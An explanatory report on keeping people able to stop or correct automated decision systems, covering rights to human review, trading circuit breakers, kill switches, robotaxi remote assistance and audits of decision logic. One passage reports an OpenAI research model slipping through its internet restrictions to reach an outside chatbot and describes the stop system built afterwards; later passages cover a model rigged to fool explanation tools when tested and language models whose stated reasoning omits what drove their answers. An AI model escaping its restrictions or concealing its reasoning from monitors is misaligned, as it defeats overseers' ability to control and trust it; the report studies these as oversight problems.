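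A review can pass all five tests and still fail to improve decisions. Some regulators reasonably treat constant agreement with the software as a warning sign, but the example of the American judges shows that frequent disagreement doesn't prove quality. An operator can measure quality more directly by mixing cases with known correct answers into the reviewers' work. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors and wrongly reverse 3 of 100 sound decisions, the operator has estimates for both rates in the break-even rule. The test cases should be copies of old files, so that planted errors don't harm anyone.

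### The case for a human decision

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of right to a human decision. It names the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. Advocates and lawmakers have usually justified new human rights by citing broad political support, an analysis of the problem and moral claims (Shany, 2023). The moral claims for a right to a human decision concern accuracy, dignity, accountability and being heard.

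One argument for human review is that it improves accuracy, because people notice exceptions. In a well-known example, Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was wrongly refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into the result. A person can understand why Taylor's record looked wrong even if nobody had programmed the software to expect such a case.

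Defenders of the right also argue that a purely statistical judgment fails to respect people as individuals. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. The philosopher Reuben Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. For example, two benefit claimants may have identical records of missed appointments, even though one was caring for a dying parent and the other forgot.

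A human decision-maker can also be held responsible. Unlike software, an official can explain a decision to a court and may lose a job over it. But putting a person in the process can just as easily protect those who are really responsible. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a worker absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

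Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

The argument from being heard is that people can usually accept an unfavourable decision more easily if they could first explain themselves to someone who listened. The Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, makes this the core of the right. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, the treaty protects people from significant automated decisions that take no account of their views. A seller who can only click "appeal" and wait for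 a standard reply has not been heard in this sense, even if a person sent it.

### The case against a general right

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects all of these as grounds for a general right. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers only state decisions that machines could plausibly make. These are high-volume decisions with enough historical data for good predictions, such as those on welfare, hiring and bail. This limit excludes many matters that now go to trial.

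Huq examines whether human decisions would be more accurate overall or better respect people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and whether machine decisions are too impersonal, poorly reasoned or harmful to society more widely. Huq argues that none of these concerns justifies a general right to a human decision. One difficulty is that people already choose the data and design the model, so the dispute is only about when people take part.

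Huq's example from Flint, Michigan, shows that preferring human judgment can lead to less accurate decisions. The city had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 it gave in to pressure from residents and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" as an alternative to human review. People could enforce this right in court, and it would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 90 percent of the accounts to which it gives a 90 percent chance of fraud are fraudulent. Unlike a right to a human reviewer, Huq's proposal would give people a claim against a badly built system.

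Calibration measures how accurate scores are across a group of cases. If a platform suspends 1,000 accounts that each have a 90 percent fraud score, and the score is perfectly calibrated, about 100 honest sellers lose their accounts. Each of them has a good reason to want someone to look at their invoices, even though the model was well calibrated. In a closed-loop decision system, the operator also can't verify the calibration of the scores it acts on unless someone finds out whether at least some of the suspended sellers were honest. Human reviewers can do this, preferably by checking a random sample as well as contested cases.

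In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl argues that the right in Article 22 has failed to achieve any of its aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. Adams-Prassl wants the law to protect people's ability to influence automated decisions, with humans "before, after, and above the loop". On a marketplace, this might mean consulting sellers before the platform sets its rules, having a person reconsider a suspension afterwards, and giving a regulator power over the whole system.

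The right has not failed on all counts if one of its aims is to stop companies from removing people altogether. The Dutch fine against Uber, now under appeal, rests on Article 22. Adams-Prassl's own proposal keeps much of the existing right, since a person who acts after the loop can review decisions on request. In Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't work. The same article reports that the EU's platform work directive adopted several of the research team's ideas. That directive also requires prior approval of suspensions, so the two approaches can be combined.

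The ICML paper focuses more on whether the right can work in practice. It distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions in advance, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions entirely. The main obstacle it raises is that the line between human and machine decisions is often unclear, and will become less clear as people and AI make more decisions together. A doctor signed Cigna's refusals, but software had selected the claims. A judge who reads an AI summary before sentencing also makes a decision that is partly the machine's.

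This is a serious problem for a ban on machine decisions, because a court would have to say exactly what the ban prohibits. It is less serious for review on request, because a regulator can ask whether the reviewer had the power, time and information to reach a different result without deciding what share of the reasoning was human. These tests are harder to apply when a reviewer meets them on paper but sees only what an AI system included in a summary. Access to the original file would help if the reviewer has time to read it.

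### If the machine is more accurate

Machines already predict many outcomes better than officials do, and Green accepts that there is evidence of this in public policy. A reviewer can still improve the decisions of a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do, if they know something relevant that the software doesn't and leave the other decisions alone.

In an invented example, 1,000 sellers contest their suspensions and the software was right about 800 of them. A reviewer who judges every file afresh from the same data gets only 750 right. A restrained reviewer changes a decision only if the seller provides convincing new evidence. This reviewer correctly reinstates 90 honest sellers and wrongly reinstates 10 fraudsters with forged documents, which leaves 880 correct decisions. The accuracy argument therefore supports restrained review, but not having a person decide every case from the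 beginning.

Dignity is a weaker reason for human review than it first appears. Having a hurried employee wrongly refuse a patient's treatment is no more respectful than having software correctly approve it. The argument is stronger when someone is accused of dishonesty or has their character judged, as in a fraud suspension, than when a bank's software declines a card payment because the account is empty.

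Someone must be accountable even when a system is very accurate, because it will still harm some people. That person should usually be the executive or official who can change the system or switch it off. A reviewer who handles 360 cases a month can do neither, so adding reviewers would do little for accountability.

The chance to be heard remains a strong reason for review in contested cases. Even if the software is right 99 percent of the time, a suspended seller can't show that their case belongs to the other 1 percent unless someone considers their explanation. That listener may not have to be human. Language models can now read a seller's explanation, request documents and give reasons for a decision. This may be enough for people who mainly want their evidence to affect the result, provided the model can change the decision. Greater accuracy won't satisfy those who want a human to take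 responsibility for it.

Some decisions are moral judgments that no later outcome can prove right or wrong, such as whether a benefit claimant had a good enough excuse for missing a deadline. Huq opposes a general right to a human decision but would still keep machines out of these cases. A model could learn to predict what officials usually decide, but its accuracy would measure only how well it copied them, including their unfair decisions.

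## Changing the system so that a person can stop or correct it

When an operator cannot have a person check every decision, it can often change the system so that people have fewer decisions to check or more time to check them. It can cap what the software may do, make it pause when something looks abnormal, delay the full effect of a decision, or send only selected cases to staff. The operator also has to choose a safe state for the system to enter when it stops making decisions. Much of the human judgment then goes into setting thresholds in advance.

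### Hard limits

A hard limit blocks any action above a certain size, or any further action after a certain number. It works even when no person could react in time, because software checks each action first. Since 2011, US rules have required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. On the New York Stock Exchange, a firm can set a maximum daily value for its trades and choose whether a breach triggers a warning, blocks new orders, or blocks new orders and also cancels waiting ones.

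A limit on the size of each action does not stop a long run of small ones. Knight Capital, for example, lost money through 4 million mostly small trades. EU rules on algorithmic trading therefore require limits on the price, value and volume of each order, and also on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange.

The invented marketplace from the earlier sections makes 50,000 adverse decisions a month, or about 70 an hour. Suppose all of these are suspensions, and a faulty update raises the rate to 2,000 an hour. If staff take two hours to notice, 4,000 sellers lose their accounts. A cap of 200 suspensions an hour would reduce that to 400. The cap is cheap to build, since it needs little more than a counter, but it would also delay the suspension of fraudulent accounts if a criminal gang opened thousands at once. It would not prevent the 2,500 wrongful suspensions in a normal month,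 which occur only three or four times an hour.

Limits can also restrict where a system operates. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for customers everywhere. Passengers lose the service on safe stretches of freeway too, but nobody has to judge each approach to a construction site while Waymo fixes the problem.

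### Automatic pauses

A pause stops the system altogether, either for a fixed time or until a person restarts it. Stock exchanges use fixed pauses called circuit breakers. These are the main US thresholds:

| Trigger | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close | All US share trading | 15 minutes |
| Index falls 13% | All US share trading | 15 minutes |
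| Index falls 20% | All US share trading | Rest of the day |
| One share stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share | At least 5 minutes |

The 7 and 13 percent triggers do not apply after 3:25 p.m. For most of the day, the price band for a large company's shares is 5 percent above and below their average price over the previous five minutes.

The 7 percent circuit breaker halted the US market on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, traders had 15 minutes to check their programs, cancel orders and look for buyers. A pause can help even when it is too short for a person to act. During a crash on 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in a major share index future for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

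A badly chosen threshold for halting trading can add to panic selling. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. A common explanation is that the thresholds were so close together that traders hurried to sell before the second one closed the market. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days.

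Circuit breakers end without anyone's approval, but EU rules for trading firms include a pause that only a person can end. Each firm must set its own limit on how many times in a row a trading strategy may run. When the strategy reaches that limit, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem.

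If the marketplace paused all automatic suspensions after 200 in an hour, the faulty update would trigger the pause in six minutes. Someone would then have to find out whether the cause was a software fault or a real wave of fraud. At 30 euros per paid hour, keeping one person on duty day and night costs about 22,000 euros a month, a third of what the 14 reviewers cost.

Chiodo and colleagues point out that someone who can abort a task only has to recognise an error, while someone who must correct the result has to be as capable as the machine. But they warn that a person who can only stop or continue a process is especially prone to fatigue and automation bias, and may lack the courage to halt it. An automatic pause helps because the system is already off and the person has to justify restarting it.

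### How quickly a stop takes effect

In September 2026, OpenAI found that an automatic stop can fail. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a research model found a gap in the internet restrictions around its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically, though staff had expected it to, and they were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

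In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping such work. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that generates the model's output uses it to check with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system has Control Room mark it as terminated, and the output software then refuses the job's requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores recent answers in a cache instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

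Researchers often change a job's own code, so OpenAI put the check that stops a job in a smaller and more uniform set of programs, which every job must use to get output from a model. A marketplace operator could likewise put its off switch in the program that closes accounts, instead of in each model that recommends closing them.

The 35 seconds cover only the time to act (*A* in the earlier time inequality), not the time to notice and understand the problem. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. If they take the full 30 minutes before ordering a stop, a faster switch would save very little time. The 30-minute rule probably matters more, because staff then know what to do when they are still unsure. Monitoring is also expensive, since OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored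 models.

### Decisions that take effect later

If a decision does not have to take effect at once, the operator can make it provisional. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives staff time to contact the customer before the money leaves.

The operator also has to decide who bears the loss while a disputed decision is reviewed. In the United States, a bank that needs more than 10 business days to investigate a disputed electronic payment must normally credit the customer with the money in the meantime. The bank then usually has up to 45 days in total to finish, and the customer can use the money while waiting.

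The marketplace could suspend a seller in stages. It could hold payouts immediately, hide the listings after 24 hours and close the account after a week. At the start, it would give the seller the reasons and a way to reply. Holding payouts comes first because it is the easiest step to reverse, since the platform can release the money. In the earlier example, fraudsters would take 285,000 euros a month from buyers if each suspension waited three hours for approval, and the immediate hold prevents most of that loss. An honest seller still goes without cash for a while and may be unable to buy stock.

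A delay is useless if nobody looks at the case before the delay ends. The seller may be on holiday, or employees may have a 30-hour queue when the delay lasts only 24 hours. The operator must therefore decide what happens when time runs out. If the suspension lapses unless an employee confirms it, this amounts to prior approval, and a backlog lets fraudulent sellers avoid suspension. If the suspension takes effect unless an employee objects, the software's decision stands in every case nobody has read. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, those would probably still count as solely automated decisions.

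### Sending only some cases to people

Many operators let software handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to staff. To do this, they need a measure of doubt. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, use Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no prediction is. If *p* is the predicted probability of one outcome, such as a borrower defaulting, the entropy in bits is

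*E*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, measured in bits, is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when the model gives each outcome a probability of 50 percent. The operator chooses a threshold and refers every case at or above it to a human reviewer. With a threshold of 0.81, reviewers see predictions between about 25 and 75 percent. Lowering it to 0.47 widens the range to about 10 to 90 percent, which catches more errors but gives reviewers more work. An operator can test different thresholds on last month's cases and choose one that would keep its reviewers busy about 80 percent of the time.

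Entropy works well for choosing which cases a person should review when the software picks the likelier outcome, because the most uncertain cases are then also the closest to the cutoff. It works less well for a marketplace that suspends accounts only above an 80 percent fraud score. An account at 50 percent has the highest possible uncertainty but isn't suspended, while one at 81 percent is suspended by a narrow margin. This marketplace should refer accounts scoring just above 80 percent to a person.

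Whether a case is worth reviewing also depends on how much the person affected could lose, as well as on how uncertain the model is. Suppose a review costs 13.33 euros and reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions they see. If a suspension has a 40 percent chance of being wrong but would cost the seller only 50 euros, the expected benefit of review is 10 euros, which is less than the review costs. If the chance is 2 percent and the loss is 20,000 euros, the expected benefit is 200 euros. High-stakes cases can therefore be worth reviewing even when the model is confident. However, a rule based only on euros would favour large businesses, and a loss of 50 euros can be serious for someone with little money.

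Sending only uncertain cases to reviewers misses those where the model is confident but wrong. Sargeant and colleagues note that neural networks can be accurate overall but give unreliable probabilities. A closed loop can make this problem worse. If a platform records every suspension as fraud and trains its model on those records, the model becomes more confident in its mistakes, and those cases may no longer reach reviewers. The operator can reduce this risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of confident decisions.

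**Differences between groups.** Earlier studies cited by Sargeant and colleagues found that models tend to be less certain about people from groups that are under-represented in the data. Historical discrimination in lending, for example, may have left some applicants with thin or incomplete credit records. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 9,000 have long records and the model is uncertain about 5 percent of them, or 450. The other 1,000 have thin records and the model is uncertain about 30 percent of them, or 300. The second group makes up a tenth of the applicants but 40 percent of those referred to a loan officer. These applicants wait longer and depend more on which officer they get, even if they are just as likely to repay.

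Some of the studies also found that letting a model abstain from uncertain cases can widen differences in accuracy between groups, and even reduce accuracy for the groups it already served worst. Sargeant and colleagues argue that putting people with uncertain cases on a slower track may be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, even though the threshold for abstaining is neutral. Their analysis uses hypothetical cases, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how often lenders cause it.

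When a person makes the final decision, the system can handle an uncertain case by withholding its prediction or by showing it with a yellow warning flag. The flag seems preferable on legal grounds because the reviewer keeps the information, but it is unclear whether it leads to better decisions. Reviewers may follow a wrong prediction despite the flag, so an operator could ask them to record a first judgment before they see the prediction.

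Neither version helps much if the reviewer has only the same thin file as the model. Referral can benefit these applicants if the loan officer asks for rent receipts or other evidence the model lacked. The lender should compare waiting times and outcomes as well as referral rates, because a group that is referred more often may get fairer decisions but wait weeks for them.

### Robotaxis and the San Francisco power cut

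Waymo's cars send uncertain cases to people while driving on public roads. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote staff answer specific questions from a car's software, which can accept or reject the advice, and that they do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad, so a long wait usually means no one is free.

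As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, or one person for every 43 vehicles. It was providing over 400,000 rides a week, which left less than two minutes of staff time per ride. By late November the fleet had grown to 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). With the same number of staff on duty, that would be one person for every 64 vehicles.

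Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on an investigation by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven robotaxi and self-driving companies the office asked refused to disclose this. The report also describes a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a stopped school bus, even though its software can reject bad advice.

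On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms reports that requests for help overwhelmed the company's staff, describing a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited in place until someone answered.

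Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops.

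SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not vehicles. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The harm was still serious. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that Waymo vehicles blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

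City officials could not get through either. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The power cut had overloaded the hotline and the remote assistance at the same time.

Average demand is a poor guide to the staff needed on such an evening. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. Seven people can just handle the resulting 400 requests an hour. If a power cut makes each car request help every six minutes, there are 8,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 133 people busy without a break. The formula for waiting times in the section on costs assumes that cases arrive independently, but cars with the same software all request the same help at once when the traffic signals go dark. Share trading has had the same problem. On 24 August 2015,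 US exchanges triggered 1,278 separate pauses in 471 shares and funds, mostly within a few hours.

Waymo could have foreseen the surge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, described the episode to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and has since said it is adapting them to its current scale. A referral threshold that suits a small fleet can overload staff as the fleet grows.

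Hiring enough people for the worst evening of the year would be expensive, and most of them would have little to do on other days. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. One decision about the region can then replace thousands about single intersections, but a mistaken decision affects every car in the region. Similarly, the marketplace could handle 1,000 appeals from a faulty update by having someone examine the update once and reverse every suspension it caused.

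### Choosing a safe state

Waiting for advice is a reasonable safe state for one car on a quiet street, but it worked badly in San Francisco, where a waiting car could block an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis also blocked each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate request. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that many self-driving cars pull over when they lose contact with remote staff. Pulling over requires a free space at the roadside. A fleet therefore needs a plan for stopping together, such as parking in places chosen in advance and returning to the depot in groups.

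OpenAI chose a simple safe state for Control Room. If the system fails, the output software denies every request, and all the research that depends on it stops. Losing some hours of research is probably better than letting a model run without a working off switch.

An insulin pump needs a safe state in which it keeps delivering insulin. When the Omnipod 5, an automated pump, has received no glucose readings for about 20 minutes, it delivers insulin at the patient's preset rate or the rate its software has recently calculated, whichever is lower. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar within an hour or two, while slightly too little usually does harm more slowly. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G delivers a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. If the problem persists, it leaves automatic mode and returns to the rate the patient and doctor set beforehand.

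Both pumps fall back on a dose that people approved in advance, so the patient can sleep through a short loss of signal. But a fixed dose doesn't adjust for meals or exercise. Frequent alarms and returns to manual mode also led some early users of the 670G to stop using automatic mode. Medtronic's later 780G can stay at the fallback rate for up to four hours, which gives the patient more time to restore the signal but prolongs the period without automatic adjustment.

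For decisions about people, the safest default depends on what they stand to lose. If a lender's software stops, applicants get no loan, which is much the same as a refusal for someone who needs the money this week. A benefits agency can instead keep paying the current amount until an official has examined the case. Delaying 1,000 proposed cuts of 200 euros a month by two weeks would cost the agency about 100,000 euros even if every cut was justified, and it could recover some of that later. If it made the cuts at once and some were wrong, it could repay the money, but a claimant might already have missed the rent.

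## Having the decision logic reviewed independently

Caps and pauses limit the damage from an unusual failure, but they don't prevent a system's ordinary mistakes, such as the invented marketplace's 2,500 wrongful suspensions a month. If many of these mistakes come from a few faults in the rules, the model or the data, an independent logic review can find those faults without checking every case.

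The reviewer can work more slowly than the system, and the cost depends much more on how complicated the logic is than on how many people it affects. A review that takes 400 hours at 100 euros an hour costs 40,000 euros, whether the platform makes 10 million decisions a month or 100 million.

A complete review has seven steps:

1. Fix the scope, meaning which decisions and which version of the software to examine, and against what standard.
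2. Obtain the records and access to the model.
3. Read the rules or, if nobody can read them, reconstruct them from the system's behaviour.
4. Test the system on a sample of real cases and on constructed ones.
5. Publish the findings.
6. Make the operator correct the faults.
7. Repeat the review when the system changes.

New York City has required parts of this for hiring software since July 2023, with disappointing results.

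### Scope and standard

A reviewer who examines only the marketplace's fraud model could miss a badly chosen cut-off, or an employee who approves every suspension without reading it. The review should therefore cover every step from the incoming data to the account's closure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules don't settle the scope, so an auditor may examine the hiring tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. Even if a tool ranks applicants reasonably well, a recruiter who invites only the top ten can turn small differences in score into large differences in who gets an interview.

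The reviewer also needs a standard before seeing any results. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe a dispute over an American model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have been rated medium or high risk. The developers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements were correct, but in practice no model could have met both fairness standards at once. An auditor who chose the standard after seeing the results could therefore have either passed or failed the model.

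*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets the audit criteria in advance, as financial auditors do. Its criteria for New York cover differences in outcome between groups, the employer's governance of the tool, and an assessment of the tool's risks.

### Records and access

Many operators cannot show how a past decision was made because nobody thought to record it. Cobbe and colleagues list what someone would later need to know about each stage of a system's life. The table adapts their list and adds invented findings from the marketplace.

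| Stage | Records to keep | What a reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, risk assessments, contracts with suppliers | The vendor designed the score for card payments, not for suspending sellers |
| Model building | Origin of the data, choice of inputs, models tried, test results | The training data counted every past suspension as proven fraud |
| Decision-making | Inputs, output, software version, time, what staff saw and did, what followed | Staff approved each suspension within five seconds |
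| Investigation | Earlier audits, their findings and any repairs | The operator had known of a fault for a year |

The approach comes from English administrative law. Judges there generally review how an official made a decision, for instance whether the official considered all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, rather than whether the decision was right. A reviewer can check software in much the same way by examining its inputs, without understanding every calculation inside the model.

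Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. At Knight Capital, a list of the software version on each server would have shown that one of the eight servers lacked the new code. If a system retrains itself, every version needs to be saved. Otherwise, a reviewer in June cannot rerun a suspension decision from March, because the model that produced it no longer exists.

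Recording everything would be a mistake, though, because reviewers would have too much to search through and the logs would become a detailed file on people who may already be vulnerable. The marketplace needs to record the inputs to each suspension decision, but probably not every page the seller looked at.

Access to the decision logic is harder to get when the operator has bought its software. Cobbe and colleagues report that an applicant in Australia could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies because the system belonged to another company and was protected as intellectual property. An operator can avoid this by making the supplier's consent to audits a condition of the purchase, since it has little bargaining power once it has signed a contract without that clause.

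A regulator with legal powers is better placed to review decisions because it can demand the data behind them. After complaints in 2019 that Apple's credit card gave men higher limits than women, New York State's financial regulator obtained the issuing bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants. In 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination, but criticised how the bank had explained its decisions. The complaints alone could not have settled the matter, since a couple comparing their credit limits don't know how the bank treated everyone else.

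### Logic that a person can read

Some decision logic is simple enough to read directly. This includes fixed rules, small decision trees (a short series of yes-or-no questions) and scorecards, which add up points. Suppose the marketplace used this scorecard instead of a trained model, and suspended every seller with 60 points or more:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Account is less than 30 days old | 20 |
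| Platform has not verified the seller's identity | 20 |
| Seller changed bank account in the past week | 25 |
| More than 5 complaints in the past 90 days | 40 |

Four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations, so a reviewer can list them all in a few minutes. Eight of them lead to suspension, and seven of those involve the complaints condition, so that condition is the first one to check.

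The reviewer compares the code with the platform's written policy. The policy refers to complaints about more than 5 percent of orders, but the programmer left out the percentage, so the code checks for more than 5 complaints. To test the effect, the reviewer invents two sellers who have both just changed bank accounts. The first has had 6 complaints from 1,000 orders, a rate of 0.6 percent. This seller gets 40 points for the complaints and 25 for the bank change, and loses their seller account. The second has had 5 complaints from 20 orders, a rate of 25 percent, but gets only the 25 points for the bank change and can keep trading. With the threshold corrected, the first seller would get 25 points and the second 65.

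The reviewer can then measure the damage by searching the log for suspended sellers whose complaint rate was 5 percent or less and who would have had fewer than 60 points without the 40 for complaints. If the search returns 600 sellers, the reviewer has found that many suspensions that the policy did not call for, after reading four lines and running one search. Some of these sellers may still be fraudsters, so the platform has to look at their cases before it reinstates them.

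The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that operators should use only readable models for high-stakes decisions. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted new arrests in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula. Where a readable model performs as well, there seems little reason to accept an opaque one. A readable model may perform worse on photographs or free text, or when fraudsters quickly learn to stay just under each threshold. An operator who claims that an opaque model performs better should have to demonstrate it by testing both kinds of model on the same cases.

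### Explanations of opaque models

When nobody can read the model, reviewers often rely on explanations that other software produces afterwards. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) discusses the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, measures how the model's score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides a score among the inputs by averaging how much each input changes the score over every order in which the inputs could be added.

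In an example of SHAP, a typical seller has a fraud score of 10. A new account alone raises it to 30, a changed bank account alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 60. The new account adds 20 points if SHAP counts it first and 40 if SHAP counts it second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 30. By the same method, the changed bank account gets 20. The two figures correctly add up to the 50 points above the typical score. But a seller who read them would expect a score of 40 without the changed bank account, when the model would have given 30. The explanation doesn't show that the two conditions together add many more points than the sum of what each adds alone.

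An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the result. Both methods only approximate the model, and Mike cites warnings that they can leave out critical parts of its logic. Rudin objects that an explanation that was always faithful would be the model itself. An explanation that is faithful in nine cases out of ten misleads people in the tenth, and they can't tell which case that is.

An operator can also deliberately manipulate the results of these methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that classified real defendants by race alone but applied a harmless rule to cases it detected as artificial. As a result, the explanations often did not list race as the most important factor. A reviewer can guard against this by choosing real cases from the log and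 changing one realistic detail at a time.

Language models are also difficult to review because they can give fluent reasons for a decision that omit what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often, even when it was wrong, and defended it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

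*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports somewhat better results for models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers put hints in questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages may not apply to whatever model an operator uses today, but the testing method still does.

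If the marketplace had a language model decide suspensions, a reviewer could resubmit 1,000 files with only the seller's country changed. If 30 outcomes change but the stated reasons still cite delivery times, those reasons are incomplete. Such tests only reveal a problem if the reviewer thinks to change the right input. Thirty inputs with ten possible values each have 10³⁰ combinations, so a reviewer can't try them all, as they could with the scorecard.

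### How many decisions to sample

Reading the logic shows what a system is supposed to do, and a random sample of its decisions shows how often the results are wrong. If a share *e* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below *e* needs a sample large enough to push this chance down to 5 percent:

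*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 3 ÷ *e*

For an error rate of 0.1 percent, *n* is 2,995, so about 3,000 sampled decisions must all be correct. The required sample size is nearly the same whether the system made 100,000 decisions or 10 million. At 20 minutes a case and 40 euros an hour, reviewing the sample costs 40,000 euros, while reviewing all of the marketplace's adverse decisions costs 667,000 euros every month.

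A single error in the sample is enough to fail this test. The reviewer would need about 4,740 decisions to show the same thing with one error, and about 6,300 with two. The reviewer should choose the sample size in advance, because enlarging the sample until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 decisions without an error.

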